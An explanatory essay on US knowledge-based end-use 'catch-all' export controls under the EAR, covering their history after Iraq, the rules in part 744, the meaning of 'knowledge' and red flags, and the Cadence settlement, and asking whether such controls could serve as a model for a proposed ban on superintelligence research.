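# Knowledge-Based End-Use Export Controls as a Model for Regulating Dual-Purpose AI Research

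## What is an end-use catch-all control, and why consider one for superintelligence?

An end-use catch-all control requires an exporter to get a license for any item, even an ordinary one, if the exporter knows, or the government has told it, that the item will serve a prohibited purpose such as making a nuclear weapon. Most export restrictions depend on what the item is, but a catch-all depends mainly on what the buyer will do with it. In the United States, these rules are part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. The EAR govern exports of commercial goods and of "dual-use" goods, which have both civil and military applications.

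Catch-all controls are relevant to AI because some legislators want to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human cognitive ability across most fields. Such a ban is hard to draft because the inputs used to build superintelligence also have many permitted uses. Arms control has long faced the same problem, and export officials have used catch-alls to address it since the early 1980s.

### Three ways to control a pump

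Suppose a US manufacturer makes a stainless-steel pump. A dairy abroad wants one to move milk, and a chemical weapons plant wants the same model to move the ingredients of a nerve agent. US law has three kinds of rules that might stop the sale to the weapons plant.

A list-based control depends on the pump's technical features. The Commerce Control List, a catalogue within the EAR, describes goods by features such as material and performance. If the pump's alloy, seals and flow rate match an entry, the manufacturer needs a license to export it to the destinations the entry covers, whether the buyer is a dairy or a weapons plant. If the pump falls just short of the entry, the list requires no license for either buyer. These distinctions can be very fine. In the Wisconsin Project's *Licensing Mass Destruction*, an account of US exports to Iraq between 1985 and 1990, certain quartz crystals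 carry a control number that marks them as especially useful for missiles, while lower grades need no license. Computers have their own entries, including one for "neural computers", which CSET, a technology-policy center at Georgetown University, cited in a 2023 commentary on export controls and AI.

An end-user control restricts sales to particular customers. BIS keeps an Entity List of companies and institutions that exporters need a license to ship to. If the weapons plant is on the list, that requirement covers any model of pump. CSET gives the AI example of Cambricon, a Chinese chip firm that BIS listed after alleging that it had tried to acquire US goods for China's military modernization. The control misses buyers who aren't on the list, so the weapons plant can order through a trading company unknown to US officials.

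An end-use control depends on what an item will be used for. Even if a pump is ordinary and the buyer is on no list, the manufacturer needs a license if it knows the pump is going to a chemical weapons plant. The same pump can go to a dairy without one. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller cannot avoid the requirement by not asking. In *"Catch All" Controls*, a speech he gave as an export policy analyst at the Commerce Department, Brian Nilsson (2000) described the fundamental principle of the US system as controlling the end use or end user rather than the capabilities of the equipment. He also said that over 95 percent of US exports at the time were subject to the EAR but not on the Commerce Control List. Catch-alls apply mostly to these unlisted items.

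The drawback of this flexibility is that the seller has to judge the customer. Nilsson conceded that the knowledge standard made catch-alls hard for exporters. The government responded with guidance on "red flags", abnormal circumstances that the exporter must resolve before shipping. His example was a small bakery ordering a high-performance computer. Many customers could order the same machine without arousing suspicion, but it doesn't fit a bakery's business.

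### Iraq and the origin of the catch-all

By Nilsson's account, US officials recognized in the 1970s that the country's export controls, among the broadest in the world, did not restrict common goods that had never needed a license. In the early 1980s the United States adopted its first catch-all control, which covered only nuclear end uses. As the Cold War wound down, the government removed whole categories of goods from its control lists. The Commerce Department processed 175,000 individual licenses in 1980 but fewer than 13,000 in the year before Nilsson spoke.

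The risk of this liberalization became clear before and during the Gulf War of 1991, when US officials discovered that Iraq had used what Nilsson called "low-level dual-use items" to make chemical and biological weapons and missiles. Putting every such item on the control list would have undone the liberalization and burdened thousands of harmless sales. The government instead left the goods generally uncontrolled and held exporters responsible for individual sales. It announced this policy, the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative (EPCI), on December 13, 1990. The Wisconsin Project's *Sensitive U.S. Exports to WMD Procurement Agents in Iraq* reports that in the same announcement the President disclosed that he had just approved supercomputers for Brazil and India. The Brazilian one was for an aircraft company that had a history of helping Iraq develop long-range missiles.

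New regulations followed on March 7, 1991. According to the White House (1991), they covered equipment, chemicals and whole plants, as well as the activities of US exporters and citizens who "know or are informed" that their efforts will assist a foreign missile, chemical or biological weapons program. The White House also promised that the rules would not unfairly restrict legitimate commerce. CSET dates the catch-alls to these years. That is right for missiles and for chemical and biological weapons, but the nuclear rule that Nilsson described is about a decade older.

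Iraq armed itself with listed goods bought under license as well as with unlisted goods. *Licensing Mass Destruction* describes two applications for the missile-grade quartz crystals that Commerce approved in ten days, without the referral to the State Department that the Wisconsin Project says it should have made. A catch-all only addresses sales that officials never see because no rule required the seller to apply for a license, so it can't prevent officials from approving the wrong applications.

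Not all the sellers were American. Companies based in Germany played a central role in Iraq's chemical weapons program, and according to the Washington Institute, a foreign-policy research group, the United States appears to have begun complaining about them to the West German government in 1984, without effect for years. West Germany, Japan and other countries later toughened their export rules. The White House sought allied support through groups in which supplier states coordinate their controls, such as the Australia Group for chemical and biological weapons. Such efforts had uneven results. In a study of nuclear trade controls, Ian Stewart argues that the Iraq episode improved international controls, but that governments preferred ad hoc and voluntary measures to universal, treaty-based ones, chiefly because their priority was to extend the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely.

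Catch-alls have spread to other countries in varying forms. The European Union's, in Article 4 of its dual-use regulation, divides responsibility differently from the American one. An exporter who is aware that unlisted goods will serve a weapon of mass destruction must notify the national authority, which decides whether the sale needs an authorization. The subject matter has stayed narrow, however. In *Testimony before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, Kevin Wolf (2024), the Commerce Department's senior export control official under President Obama, observed that allied countries' export laws are largely based on, and limited to, the nonproliferation aims of the 1990s. He urged the United States to help its allies acquire wider powers, including over end uses. If he is right, many allied governments would need new legislation before they could add advanced AI to their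 lists of prohibited end uses.

### Research that serves two purposes

In November 2026, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act was in committee in both chambers of Congress, as Landes reported in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control*. Any ban has to deal with dual-purpose research, whose results both improve ordinary AI products and bring superintelligence closer.

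If a team finds a way to train a language model to the same quality with half the computing power, a firm that runs a customer-service assistant can train its model for half the money. A company at the frontier of the field can use the same code to train a more capable model than before on the same budget.

Another example is a method that lets a coding program work on one task for many hours without losing track of what it has done. A researcher might develop it with only online shops and banks in mind, since they would pay for a way to maintain their software. But AI companies also build their models by writing software and running long experiments, so the method would automate part of the work that leads to the next, more general model.

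The two older kinds of control work poorly in such cases. A list of technologies would need a technical feature that separates the harmless result from the dangerous one, but in both examples they are the same result. A list of names would not separate harmless work from dangerous work either, since a company such as Google both sells everyday products and trains frontier models. A rule based on known end use would, it seems, let the customer-service firm and the bank continue as before, and would apply only to people who knew that their work was going into a superintelligence. Such a rule would also not require anyone to define in advance which algorithms are dangerous.

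In 2023, CSET suggested a related approach to military uses of AI. Where officials cannot write clear and enforceable technical thresholds for the AI systems that worry them, they could control what US persons do to support foreign military, security or intelligence services, even when the underlying AI is open source and not on any control list. This shows that export lawyers were already moving toward controls on activity and purpose because some technology could not be defined. But the argument supports a superintelligence ban less than it appears to. One of CSET's cases is a company that plans to export a US-origin AI model that might help someone develop a missile. In that case, the AI is the item being exported, and the prohibited end use is a weapon that everyone can recognize. Under a superintelligence ban, AI would be both the item and the prohibited end use, and the law would have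 to describe something nobody has yet built.

### "Super Intelligence" in federal documents

The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the data-center rule of November 2026, contains a knowledge-based end-use control but does not address superintelligence. Readers may think it does because it refers throughout to "Super Intelligence" semiconductors and "SI" models, but according to a footnote, the phrase stands in for "artificial intelligence".

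The cause is Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, which President Trump signed on September 29, 2026. The Hindustan Times published the full text in *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*. Section 2 of the order requires executive agencies, as far as the law permits, to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in correspondence, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory documents. Section 3 defines the new terms as the technologies that count as "artificial intelligence" under 15 U.S.C. § 9401(3).

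That meaning is very broad. The definition comes from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, now in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, and covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that humans set. A program that recommends shoes to an online shopper is "Super Intelligence" under this definition. The data-center rule exempts such "commercial recommender systems", but the exemption would make no sense if the phrase had its usual meaning. The Week's *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?* notes that the AI industry uses the term for systems more capable than humans at every imaginable skill.

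The order did not change earlier documents, so federal documents now use both "AI" and "SI" for the same technology. The data-center rule, for example, restricts "SI" chips and, in the same summary, rescinds the January 2025 "AI Diffusion Rule." The National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov* warns that a federal document that never mentions artificial intelligence may still be about it, under the new name.

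The meaning of "Super Intelligence" could still change. The order gave the President's science adviser 60 days to propose a statutory definition that reflects the capabilities of current frontier systems. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) puts the deadline in late November and notes that the order does not say whether the proposal will be public and that only Congress can change the statutory definition. The term may also spread beyond the executive branch. According to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026), the President has said that the Securities and Exchange Commission will make it mandatory, though a binding rule could face a First Amendment challenge. For now, "Super Intelligence", capitalized and written as two words, usually means AI in general, while "superintelligence" means what the ban bill would prohibit.

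### From shipments to research

A catch-all control typically applies when a seller transfers an item to a buyer. Much AI research involves no such transfer, because one team in a company develops a training method and another team in the same company uses it. CSET lists activities that take place entirely within the United States and involve no foreign person among those that US export rules do not or could not reach. A superintelligence ban could borrow the design of the catch-all, including its knowledge test, but to cover this kind of research it would need its own statute and a trigger other than an export.

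Even if the test can apply, it may not sort the research correctly. A pump ends up in either a dairy or a weapons plant, but a training method can have safe and dangerous uses at the same time, and the researcher who publishes it may know that it will. Wolf remarked that officials created the present export control system when it was easier to tell civil applications from military ones, and dual-purpose research is a harder case than most of those he had in view. If knowing about the dangerous use is enough to trigger the rule, it may stop a large part of ordinary AI research, but if the rule requires something more, such as an intention to build superintelligence or a contract with someone who has that intention, it may stop very little.

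## How does the US rule work, step by step?

Whether a knowledge test stops too much or too little research depends partly on the other conditions a case must meet. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Prohibitions*, part 736 of the EAR, lets a person carry out any transaction without a license unless a provision requires one. It then sets out ten prohibitions.

The catch-alls operate through General Prohibition Five. Without a license, nobody may "knowingly export, reexport, or transfer (in-country)" an item subject to the EAR to an end use or end user that part 744 prohibits. An end-use case therefore has four elements: an item subject to the EAR, a movement of that item, a prohibited end use, and knowledge. BIS can also create the license requirement by notice, even without knowledge. Otherwise, if an element is missing, the catch-all does not apply, though another prohibition,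 such as an embargo, still may.

### Items and movements

An item can be a physical good, a piece of software or "technology", which roughly means technical information. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the EAR cover nearly everything located in the United States and goods of US origin anywhere in the world. They also cover some foreign products. A pump built by a Dutch firm, for example, is generally covered if controlled American parts make up more than 25 percent of its value, or more than 10 percent for a few destinations such as Cuba. Certain goods that foreign factories make with US technology or equipment are covered even if they contain no American parts. The main exclusions are published information and the results of fundamental research.

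An item can be subject to the EAR without needing a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) labels items that are subject to the regulations but not on the Commerce Control List "EAR99", and exporters can usually ship these without a license. The catch-alls add a license requirement to any that the list already imposes, so they also apply to listed goods. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* confirm that an item with no missile-related listing can still need a license under the missile catch-all.

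The movement can be an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer. An export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States, or a "deemed export", which is the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. A reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change in the end use or end user of an item within the same foreign country, so the item need not cross a border. If a foreign dairy lawfully buys an American pump and then decides to use it to make nerve agent, the change of use is a transfer that needs a license. The definition does not cover changes within the United States, so an American dairy that sells its pump to another American company has not made an in-country transfer.

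### The prohibited end uses

The nuclear catch-all is section 744.2, *Restrictions on certain nuclear end-uses*, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. An exporter who knows that an item "will be used directly or indirectly" in certain nuclear activities needs a license, unless the destination is on a list of exempt countries. The first activity is work on nuclear explosives, including "research on or development, design, manufacture, construction, testing or maintenance" of a device or its components.

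The other activities need not involve a weapon. The section covers reactors and fuel plants that have no obligation to accept inspection safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency, or that do not meet that obligation. It also covers some especially sensitive facilities, such as those that separate isotopes or reprocess irradiated material, whether or not inspectors have access. A reactor that only generates electricity can therefore be a prohibited end use if it lacks safeguards, and officials do not have to prove that its owner wants a bomb.

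The missile catch-all is narrower geographically. Section 744.3, listed in the eCFR as *Restrictions on certain rocket systems*, requires an exporter to get a license if it knows that an item will be used to design, develop, produce, operate, install, maintain or repair certain rockets and drones. For systems with a range of at least 300 kilometers, the requirement applies to projects in or by countries in Country Group D:4. For systems of any range that are meant to deliver chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, it applies worldwide, except for the governmental nuclear-delivery programs of the United States, Britain and France.

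Section 744.4, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on certain chemical and biological weapons end-uses*, lists nearly the same activities, adds "stockpiling", and applies to chemical and biological weapons "in or by any country or destination, worldwide". It also covers whole plants for making certain chemical weapons ingredients, except in Australia Group countries.

The phrase "directly or indirectly" appears only in the nuclear section, 744.2. CSET's summary attaches it to all three sections, which makes the missile and chemical rules sound broader than their text. Suppose a pump cools the computers on which engineers simulate a nuclear device. The pump is not part of a bomb, but it is used at least indirectly in the research, so section 744.2 seems to cover the sale. If the engineers were designing a missile, the government would have to argue that cooling the computers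 is a use "in" the missile's design, which is plausible but less certain. Section 744.2 does not specify how indirect a use can be, so it is unclear whether it would also cover a pump for the weapons laboratory's canteen.

All three sections use the word "will", so an exporter's knowledge that an item could be used for a weapon is not enough. Pumps, computers and most other industrial goods could be used that way.

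### How early "development" begins

The rule covers early work on weapons, since a rule that applied only to finished weapons would come too late. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of Terms* defines "development" as covering "all stages prior to serial production", such as "design, design research, design analyses, design concepts", the assembly and testing of prototypes, and pilot production. Sections 744.3 and 744.4 use this defined term. Section 744.2 uses the word without the quotation marks that signal a definition, but it lists "research" separately, so it also covers early work.

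A missile project can therefore trigger the license requirement before anyone builds a part. Engineers comparing two engine layouts on paper are already working on design concepts. If an American company knows that they will use its software for the comparison, and the planned missile meets the other conditions of section 744.3, the company needs a license. The definition of development sets no minimum budget or chance of success, so a project that will probably fail still counts.

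Design research is harder to separate from more general science. The same definitions separately define "basic scientific research" as work done mainly to acquire new knowledge of fundamental principles and "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective". Measuring how acid corrodes titanium might be basic research in a university laboratory, but it looks like design research when a missile team does it to choose a lining for its propellant tank. The experiment and the data could be identical, so an outsider would have to look at what the researchers were trying to do.

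### Support by US persons

Sections 744.2 to 744.4 apply only when an item subject to the EAR is involved. An American engineer could avoid them by moving abroad and working on a foreign missile with foreign tools. Section 744.6 closes this gap by regulating what the person does. The authority for it comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in a 2021 rule that the Act directs the President to control exports and also to control US persons' activities connected with weapons of mass destruction, missiles and foreign military intelligence.

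CSET lists as "U.S. persons" citizens, permanent residents, certain protected individuals such as refugees, companies organized under US law with their foreign branches, and anyone physically in the United States. The eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"* bars all of them from "support" for listed weapons activities without a license. Support includes shipping an item *not* subject to the EAR between foreign countries, or transferring it within one, while knowing that it will be used for such an activity. It also includes facilitating the shipment or transfer.

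The last part of the definition requires no shipment. It covers "any contract, service, or employment you know may assist or benefit" the prohibited activity, such as financing, freight forwarding or negotiation. Under the item-based catch-alls, the exporter must know that the item *will* be used for the weapon, but a US person provides support by performing a service they know *may* assist or benefit it. CSET gives the example of an American who uses an AI model to develop a novel biological weapon. Section 744.6 prohibits this regardless of who made the model or how freely available it is.

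The broad meaning of "support" is easier to accept because the list of activities is short: nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, plants for chemical weapons ingredients, and military intelligence in specified countries. Most of these also have country limits. The section does not apply where another department, such as Energy or State, already requires a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024) proposed adding military end users, military production and foreign intelligence services, and clarifying what support means. As of November 28, 2026, the general prohibition that corresponds to section 744.6 still covered military intelligence but none of the proposed additions.

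### Licenses and later dealings

A person who meets all the conditions must apply for a license, which BIS may grant. Officials review applications involving missiles or chemical and biological weapons case by case, and they must deny a license if they conclude that the export would make a "material contribution" to the weapon. They apply the same test when a US person seeks a license to support any of the weapons activities in section 744.6, but an application to support military intelligence faces a presumption of denial.

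The nuclear rule has no such automatic denial. According to the eCFR text, the factors officials weigh include whether the item suits the stated use, whether the buyer has engaged in clandestine procurement, what assurances the buyer has given, and the importing country's record on nonproliferation. Another is whether the item will be used in research on a plant for enriching uranium or reprocessing fuel.

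So the catch-all requires exporters to apply for a license, but for items that matter to a missile or a chemical weapon it comes close to a ban. Exporters have few ways to avoid applying. The EAR contain many "license exceptions", which allow certain kinds of shipment without an application, but none apply to the missile and chemical-biological catch-alls, and the nuclear rule allows only a narrow one for some technology and software going to exempt countries.

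General Prohibition Ten extends responsibility to people who deal with an item before or after someone else breaks the rules. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, nobody may sell, finance, store, use, forward or service an item subject to the EAR with knowledge that a violation involving it has occurred or is about to occur. A warehouse owner who learns that crates in the building left the United States illegally may not keep storing them. No license exception applies to this prohibition.

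### Penalties and fault

The Export Control Reform Act sets the penalties in 50 U.S.C. 4819. Willfully violating the controls, or willfully attempting or conspiring to do so, is a crime that carries a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. After a conviction, the offender forfeits property used in the violation and any proceeds from it, and the Secretary of Commerce may bar the offender from exporting for up to ten years.

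The Secretary may impose a civil fine for each violation of up to $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The limit is therefore $300,000 for a $60,000 order and $4 million for a $2 million order. The government generally raises the $300,000 figure each year for inflation, according to the University of Rochester's *Violations / Penalties*. The Secretary may also revoke a violator's licenses or prohibit it from exporting, which could cost a company that depends on foreign sales more than the fine.

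The criminal provision requires willfulness, which in criminal law usually means that the person knew the conduct was unlawful. The civil provision specifies no mental state, and neither does the basic violation in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Enforcement and Protective Measures*, which is doing something the regulations prohibit. If a clerk misreads a specification and ships a listed pump without the required license, the company has committed a civil violation even though nobody there realized it. Officials may still consider culpability when setting the fine, and they treat voluntary disclosure as mitigating and a deliberate decision to hide a significant violation as aggravating.

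Civil liability without fault matters much less under a catch-all. Suppose the clerk ships an *unlisted* pump to a weapons plant that has convincingly posed as a dairy. Without knowledge or a notice from BIS, the company needed no license, so it has not violated the catch-all. Without such a notice, knowledge is part of the violation, and the government has to establish it even to collect a civil fine.

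For the rule to apply, the exporter must know the end use, but nothing in the text requires it to know the law as well. A sales manager who reads that a pump is going into a long-range missile appears to know enough for civil liability, even without having heard of section 744.3. A criminal conviction would also require willfulness. General Prohibition Ten requires more knowledge, because the person must know that a *violation* has occurred or is going to occur.

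### One order, with the facts changed

Suppose a fertilizer company in a Group D:4 country that is under no embargo asks to buy twelve acid-resistant pumps from a manufacturer in Ohio at $5,000 each. The pumps are not on the Commerce Control List, the buyer is not on any restricted list, and the order fits what the company says about its plant. The manufacturer needs no license, so it documents the sale, clears customs and ships the pumps.

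Now suppose that before shipment the buyer's engineer mentions in an email that the pumps will feed propellant to a prototype engine for a rocket with a range of 500 kilometers. The pumps, price and customer are the same, but the manufacturer now knows that the pumps will be used to develop a rocket covered by section 744.3. It has to stop and apply for a license.

Whether the sale needs a license depends on details of the rocket. A government worksheet, *Rocket Systems and Unmanned Air Vehicles End-Use Check*, covers these details in order, starting with whether the sale involves a nuclear-delivery program of the United States, Britain or France. This sale does not. If the engineer had described a weather rocket with a range of 100 kilometers and no weapons role, section 744.3 would not require a license. If he had written only "a rocket", and the manufacturer could not find out its range,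 the section would require one, because it covers rockets in Group D:4 countries whose range the exporter cannot determine. This provision applies only if the exporter knows the pumps are for a rocket.

The project's location also matters. If the 500-kilometer rocket belonged to a company in a country outside Group D:4, the sale would need a license under section 744.3 only if the rocket was meant to deliver a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. The rule covers early-stage work too. Engineers who had no prototype yet and wanted one pump to help them choose between two design concepts would still be engaged in development.

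The timing of the email matters more. If it arrives a month after the pumps do, the original sale remains lawful, because the test applies "at the time of export". But if the fertilizer company then sells the pumps to a rocket workshop across town, knowing what the workshop builds, it makes an in-country transfer and needs a BIS license, even though both companies are foreign. If it sells them without a license and the manufacturer finds out, General Prohibition Ten bars the manufacturer from servicing the pumps. A shipment of spare parts would be a new export, made with knowledge, and would need its own license under General Prohibition Five.

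Suppose instead that the pumps come from a German factory and contain no American parts or technology. The pumps are not subject to the EAR, so section 744.3 does not apply. But if the manufacturer's American sales manager knows about the missile and arranges the shipment, she is facilitating it and needs a license under section 744.6. A German colleague in Germany who arranged the same shipment for a German company would not need a BIS license.

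In the original version, with American pumps and an early email, the manufacturer applies to BIS for a license. Officials consider what the pumps will do, how much they will contribute to the rocket, what the buyer's country is trying to build, that country's nonproliferation record, any assurances the buyer offers and whether a contract already existed. The regulation sets no numerical threshold for a material contribution. If the engine depends on these pumps for its propellant flow, officials will probably deny the license. The manufacturer might argue that the pumps are ordinary and that the team could easily manage without them. If officials agreed that the contribution was not material, they could grant the license. The manufacturer would then have to notify BIS in writing immediately if it received information from which a reasonably prudent person would know that a material fact in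 its application had changed.

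## When does an exporter "know" the end use?

In the pump example, the manufacturer knew what the pumps were for because the engineer had said so in an email. Buyers with something to hide rarely write such emails, so the EAR define knowledge to include more than what a buyer has admitted.

### The definition

In 15 CFR 772.1, BIS defines knowledge to include both positive knowledge that a circumstance exists or is substantially certain to occur and "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". A manufacturer that reads the engineer's email has positive knowledge. Without the email, the manufacturer has no proof. But if the fertilizer company asks for seals that resist rocket propellant and wants them delivered to an engine test site, the manufacturer may well be aware of a high probability that the seals are for rockets.

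Awareness is a state of mind, so officials have to infer it from evidence, and the definition gives two grounds for doing so. One is conscious disregard of known facts, as when a sales manager reads "engine test site" on the order and ships anyway. The other is willful avoidance of facts, as when she suspects what the buyer's website would show and deliberately doesn't open it. A manager who missed the clue has done neither, so on the plain words of the definition she did not know the end use, even if a more careful colleague would have worked it out.

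The phrase "reason to know" complicates this reading. Lawyers usually use it for facts that a reasonable person would have inferred from the available information, whether or not the person in question did. The EAR treat "reason to know" and "reason to believe" as variants of "know" with the same definition, which suggests that these phrases add nothing to "know". By contrast, the Treasury Department's *§ 850.216* (2024), part of its rules on American investment in sensitive foreign technology, lists "reason to know" separately from actual knowledge and awareness of a high probability.

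Carlson and Huneke's *How Not to Stand Out Like a Sore Thumb (Part 2)* traces the "high probability" wording to the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the US law against bribing foreign officials. That law has used the wording since 1988, and the EAR has used it since 1996. The bribery law excuses a person who actually believes that the circumstance does not exist, but the EAR definition has no such clause. An exporter who honestly but mistakenly held that belief would have to argue that it was never aware of a high probability.

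### Knowledge of future events

Buyers use goods after the exporter ships them, so a definition of knowledge limited to existing facts would miss a buyer who had not yet begun the restricted use. The words "future occurrence" in the definition cover that buyer. BIS applies this idea in its guidance on chip exports, which lists a customer's intention to make restricted supercomputers or integrated circuits in the future as one warning sign.

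Any rule about what research will lead to would depend on this part of the definition, but the forecasts that export law requires are fairly short. Missile "development" includes early design work, so a company that sells software to a rocket team only has to foresee what the team will do with it, perhaps next month. A law on AI research could require a similar forecast of whether someone will use a method in a project to build superintelligence. If the law instead covered methods that will eventually *result in* superintelligence, a researcher would have to predict what many other people will do over several years. The definition would apply to that prediction too, but it was written for sellers who can question their customers.

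The definition also means that each prohibition requires less certainty than its wording suggests. Under a catch-all for items that "will" serve a weapon, an exporter only has to be aware of a high probability that the item will do so. The threshold is lower still for US-person support, which covers services that "may" assist. Awareness of a high probability that a service may assist is enough, and almost any engineering work for a missile team would qualify.

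### Red flags and the duty to inquire

BIS explains how exporters should act under the knowledge standard in its "Know Your Customer" guidance, supplement no. 3 to part 732 of the EAR. An exporter has no duty to verify what the customer says unless there is a red flag or the EAR expressly require a check. If the fertilizer company says the pumps are for fertilizer and nothing about the order is odd, the manufacturer can rely on that statement and repeat it in its export documents.

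A red flag creates a duty to inquire. General examples include a customer who declines routine installation, pays cash for an expensive item that buyers normally finance, or names a freight forwarder as the final destination. Recognizing others takes technical knowledge, such as an order for 120-volt equipment in a country that runs on 220 volts. BIS's list of red flags had grown to 29 entries by May 2026, many of them about chip-making, and BIS does not treat it as complete.

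To resolve a flag, the exporter has to find an explanation that fits the facts. Suppose the fertilizer company declines installation of its twelve pumps. If the manufacturer learns that the company's own technicians installed the same model last year, that explains the flag and the sale can go ahead. If the company refuses to discuss it, the manufacturer should either drop the sale or send BIS the information, usually as a license application. An exporter that proceeds anyway risks, in BIS's words, "having had 'knowledge'" of the violation.

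BIS leaves the exporter less judgment on some red flags. If a bridge or tunnel connects a building that makes older chips to one that makes advanced chips, BIS treats the two as a single facility unless it has issued an advisory opinion to the contrary. The customer's assurances therefore cannot resolve that flag. Under another flag, added in September 2025, an exporter that knows a foreign company has an owner on the Entity List must find out how large the owner's stake is. If it cannot, it must get a license if exporting to the owner would require one. BIS suspended this flag for a year in November 2025.

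BIS also tells exporters not to "self-blind". A company may not instruct its sales staff to keep customers from mentioning the end use, and BIS usually treats a policy of avoiding bad news as an aggravating factor when it sets a penalty. This limits exporters' ability to avoid a knowledge test by learning as little as possible. But the duty covers only information that reaches a firm in the normal course of business. If a distributor of standard pumps hears little from its customers, it has no general obligation to investigate them.

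The guidance's legal status is uncertain. BIS writes that exporters "have a duty to check out the suspicious circumstances", but also that the guidance "does not change or interpret the EAR". The most natural reading of the two statements together is that ignoring a red flag isn't itself a violation, but is evidence of conscious disregard or willful avoidance if the goods turn out to serve a prohibited use.

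### The 2004 proposal

BIS tried to add an objective test to the definition in *Revised “Knowledge” Definition, Revision of “Red Flags” Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004), which proposed replacing awareness of a high probability with awareness that the existence or future occurrence of a fact "is more likely than not". A party would also have had knowledge if "a reasonable person in that party's situation would conclude" as much from the facts and circumstances. Two smaller edits would have moved the definition further toward an objective test by letting officials infer awareness from evidence other than disregard and avoidance, and by no longer requiring that the facts a person disregarded be "known to" that person.

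Under the existing definition, the manager who missed the words "engine test site" can say that she never noticed them. The proposed definition would have made her knowledge depend instead on what a reasonable pump manufacturer would have concluded from the order.

BIS denied that "more likely than not" changed the standard. In its experience, companies already treated a fact as highly probable once it was more likely than not, and a business that saw signs of a weapons use would apply for a license or give up the sale under either wording. That may well be how careful companies behave, but it doesn't show what the government has to prove against a careless one. A 55 percent chance is more likely than not, but it isn't high in the ordinary sense.

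In return, BIS offered a safe harbor. An exporter could report its red flags and how it had resolved them. If BIS agreed, or said it would not respond, the exporter would be protected from penalties based on those flags. This did not protect anyone who actually knew the flags were justified or had withheld information. BIS expected to answer most reports within 45 days.

BIS's *Record of Comments* includes letters from Boeing, Sun Microsystems, the Semiconductor Industry Association and a section of the American Bar Association. According to the withdrawal notice in the Federal Register (2006), BIS received 18 comments, nine of them from associations. Commenters most often objected that the new definition changed the substance of the old one and did not just clarify it. They also complained that BIS had given no reason for the change. Several predicted that few firms would use the safe harbor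 because it was long and complicated, and an ordinary license application would probably be faster.

BIS withdrew the whole proposal on October 18, 2006, concluding that it would neither clarify the public's responsibilities nor make the regulations more effective. The definition therefore kept the phrase "high probability" and did not gain a reasonable-person standard. The notice did not settle whether the commenters or BIS had been right about the existing standard.

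### Cadence Design Systems

Two decades later, BIS relied heavily on "reason to know" in a settlement with Cadence Design Systems, a California company that sells software and hardware for designing computer chips. In February 2015 BIS put China's National University of Defense Technology on the Entity List because the university had used American components in its TianHe supercomputers, which officials believed were used in nuclear weapons work. According to BIS's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems* (2025), Cadence's Chinese subsidiary kept supplying Central South CAD Center (CSCC), an alias for the university. Over five years the subsidiary made 56 unlicensed sales and loans worth $45.3 million.

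Many employees had seen signs of the connection. A few months after the listing, one warned colleagues by email to call the customer CSCC because the subject was "too sensitive". The customer database listed CSCC's address as 54 Beiya Road in Changsha, which does not exist; 54 Deya Road is on the university's campus. Sales staff requested training invitations for CSCC personnel, and the subsidiary addressed the invitations to people at the university. Engineers supervised an installation at the university's north gate, and a technician described a site as a "military based campus". Kharon, a risk-data firm, cites court documents in reporting that one employee drafted a presentation to tell colleagues that Cadence could not do business with the university.

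Managers outside China also had some of the facts. In 2016 the vice president for the Asia Pacific region told a colleague that CSCC designed chips for TianHe, the supercomputer program that had put the university on the list. In 2020 a credit manager reported that there was "literally nothing" about CSCC in English, and that a colleague had found nothing in Chinese either. A finance executive suggested relying on the customer's payment history, and another $15.6 million in exports followed. Cadence had asked CSCC for a letter of assurance in 2019, but such a letter would not explain why CSCC's equipment was on a military campus.

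Cadence's American lawyers discovered the red flags in September 2020 and halted the account. The company then moved CSCC's software and chip designs to Phytium, a firm that one employee called "the same customer". BIS charged the transfer under General Prohibition Ten as dealing in items with knowledge of an earlier violation.

On July 28, 2025, the government announced that Cadence would plead guilty to criminal charges and settle with BIS. The Justice Department's *United States v. Cadence Design Systems, Inc* (2025) puts the combined penalties and forfeiture at more than $140.6 million. BIS's share was a $95.3 million civil penalty, and it agreed to credit half of that once Cadence had paid the criminal penalty.

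In each of the 56 charges over CSCC, BIS alleged that the subsidiary acted with "reason to know, including awareness of a high probability", that the university would be the end user. At one point in the order, BIS went further and cited awareness of circumstances "that should have prompted further due diligence", a phrase that is not in the definition of knowledge. Under that wording, failing to follow up a red flag would count as knowledge, which comes close to the reasonable-person test that BIS withdrew in 2006. Cadence admitted the conduct and settled, so no court had to decide whether the definition reaches that far.

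Brent Carlson, in an analysis published by NYU's program on corporate compliance, calls the case an escalation in BIS's use of the full definition. Hughes Hubbard's *$140M US Export Controls Enforcement Action* adds that BIS was responding to members of Congress who had criticized it in late 2024 for neglecting that definition. Both are probably right about the agency's direction, but the evidence against Cadence was so strong that the case shows little about cases with weaker proof. BIS (2025) announced that employees had "knowingly" transferred the technology, and the Justice Department said the exports were made "despite having knowledge" of the alias.

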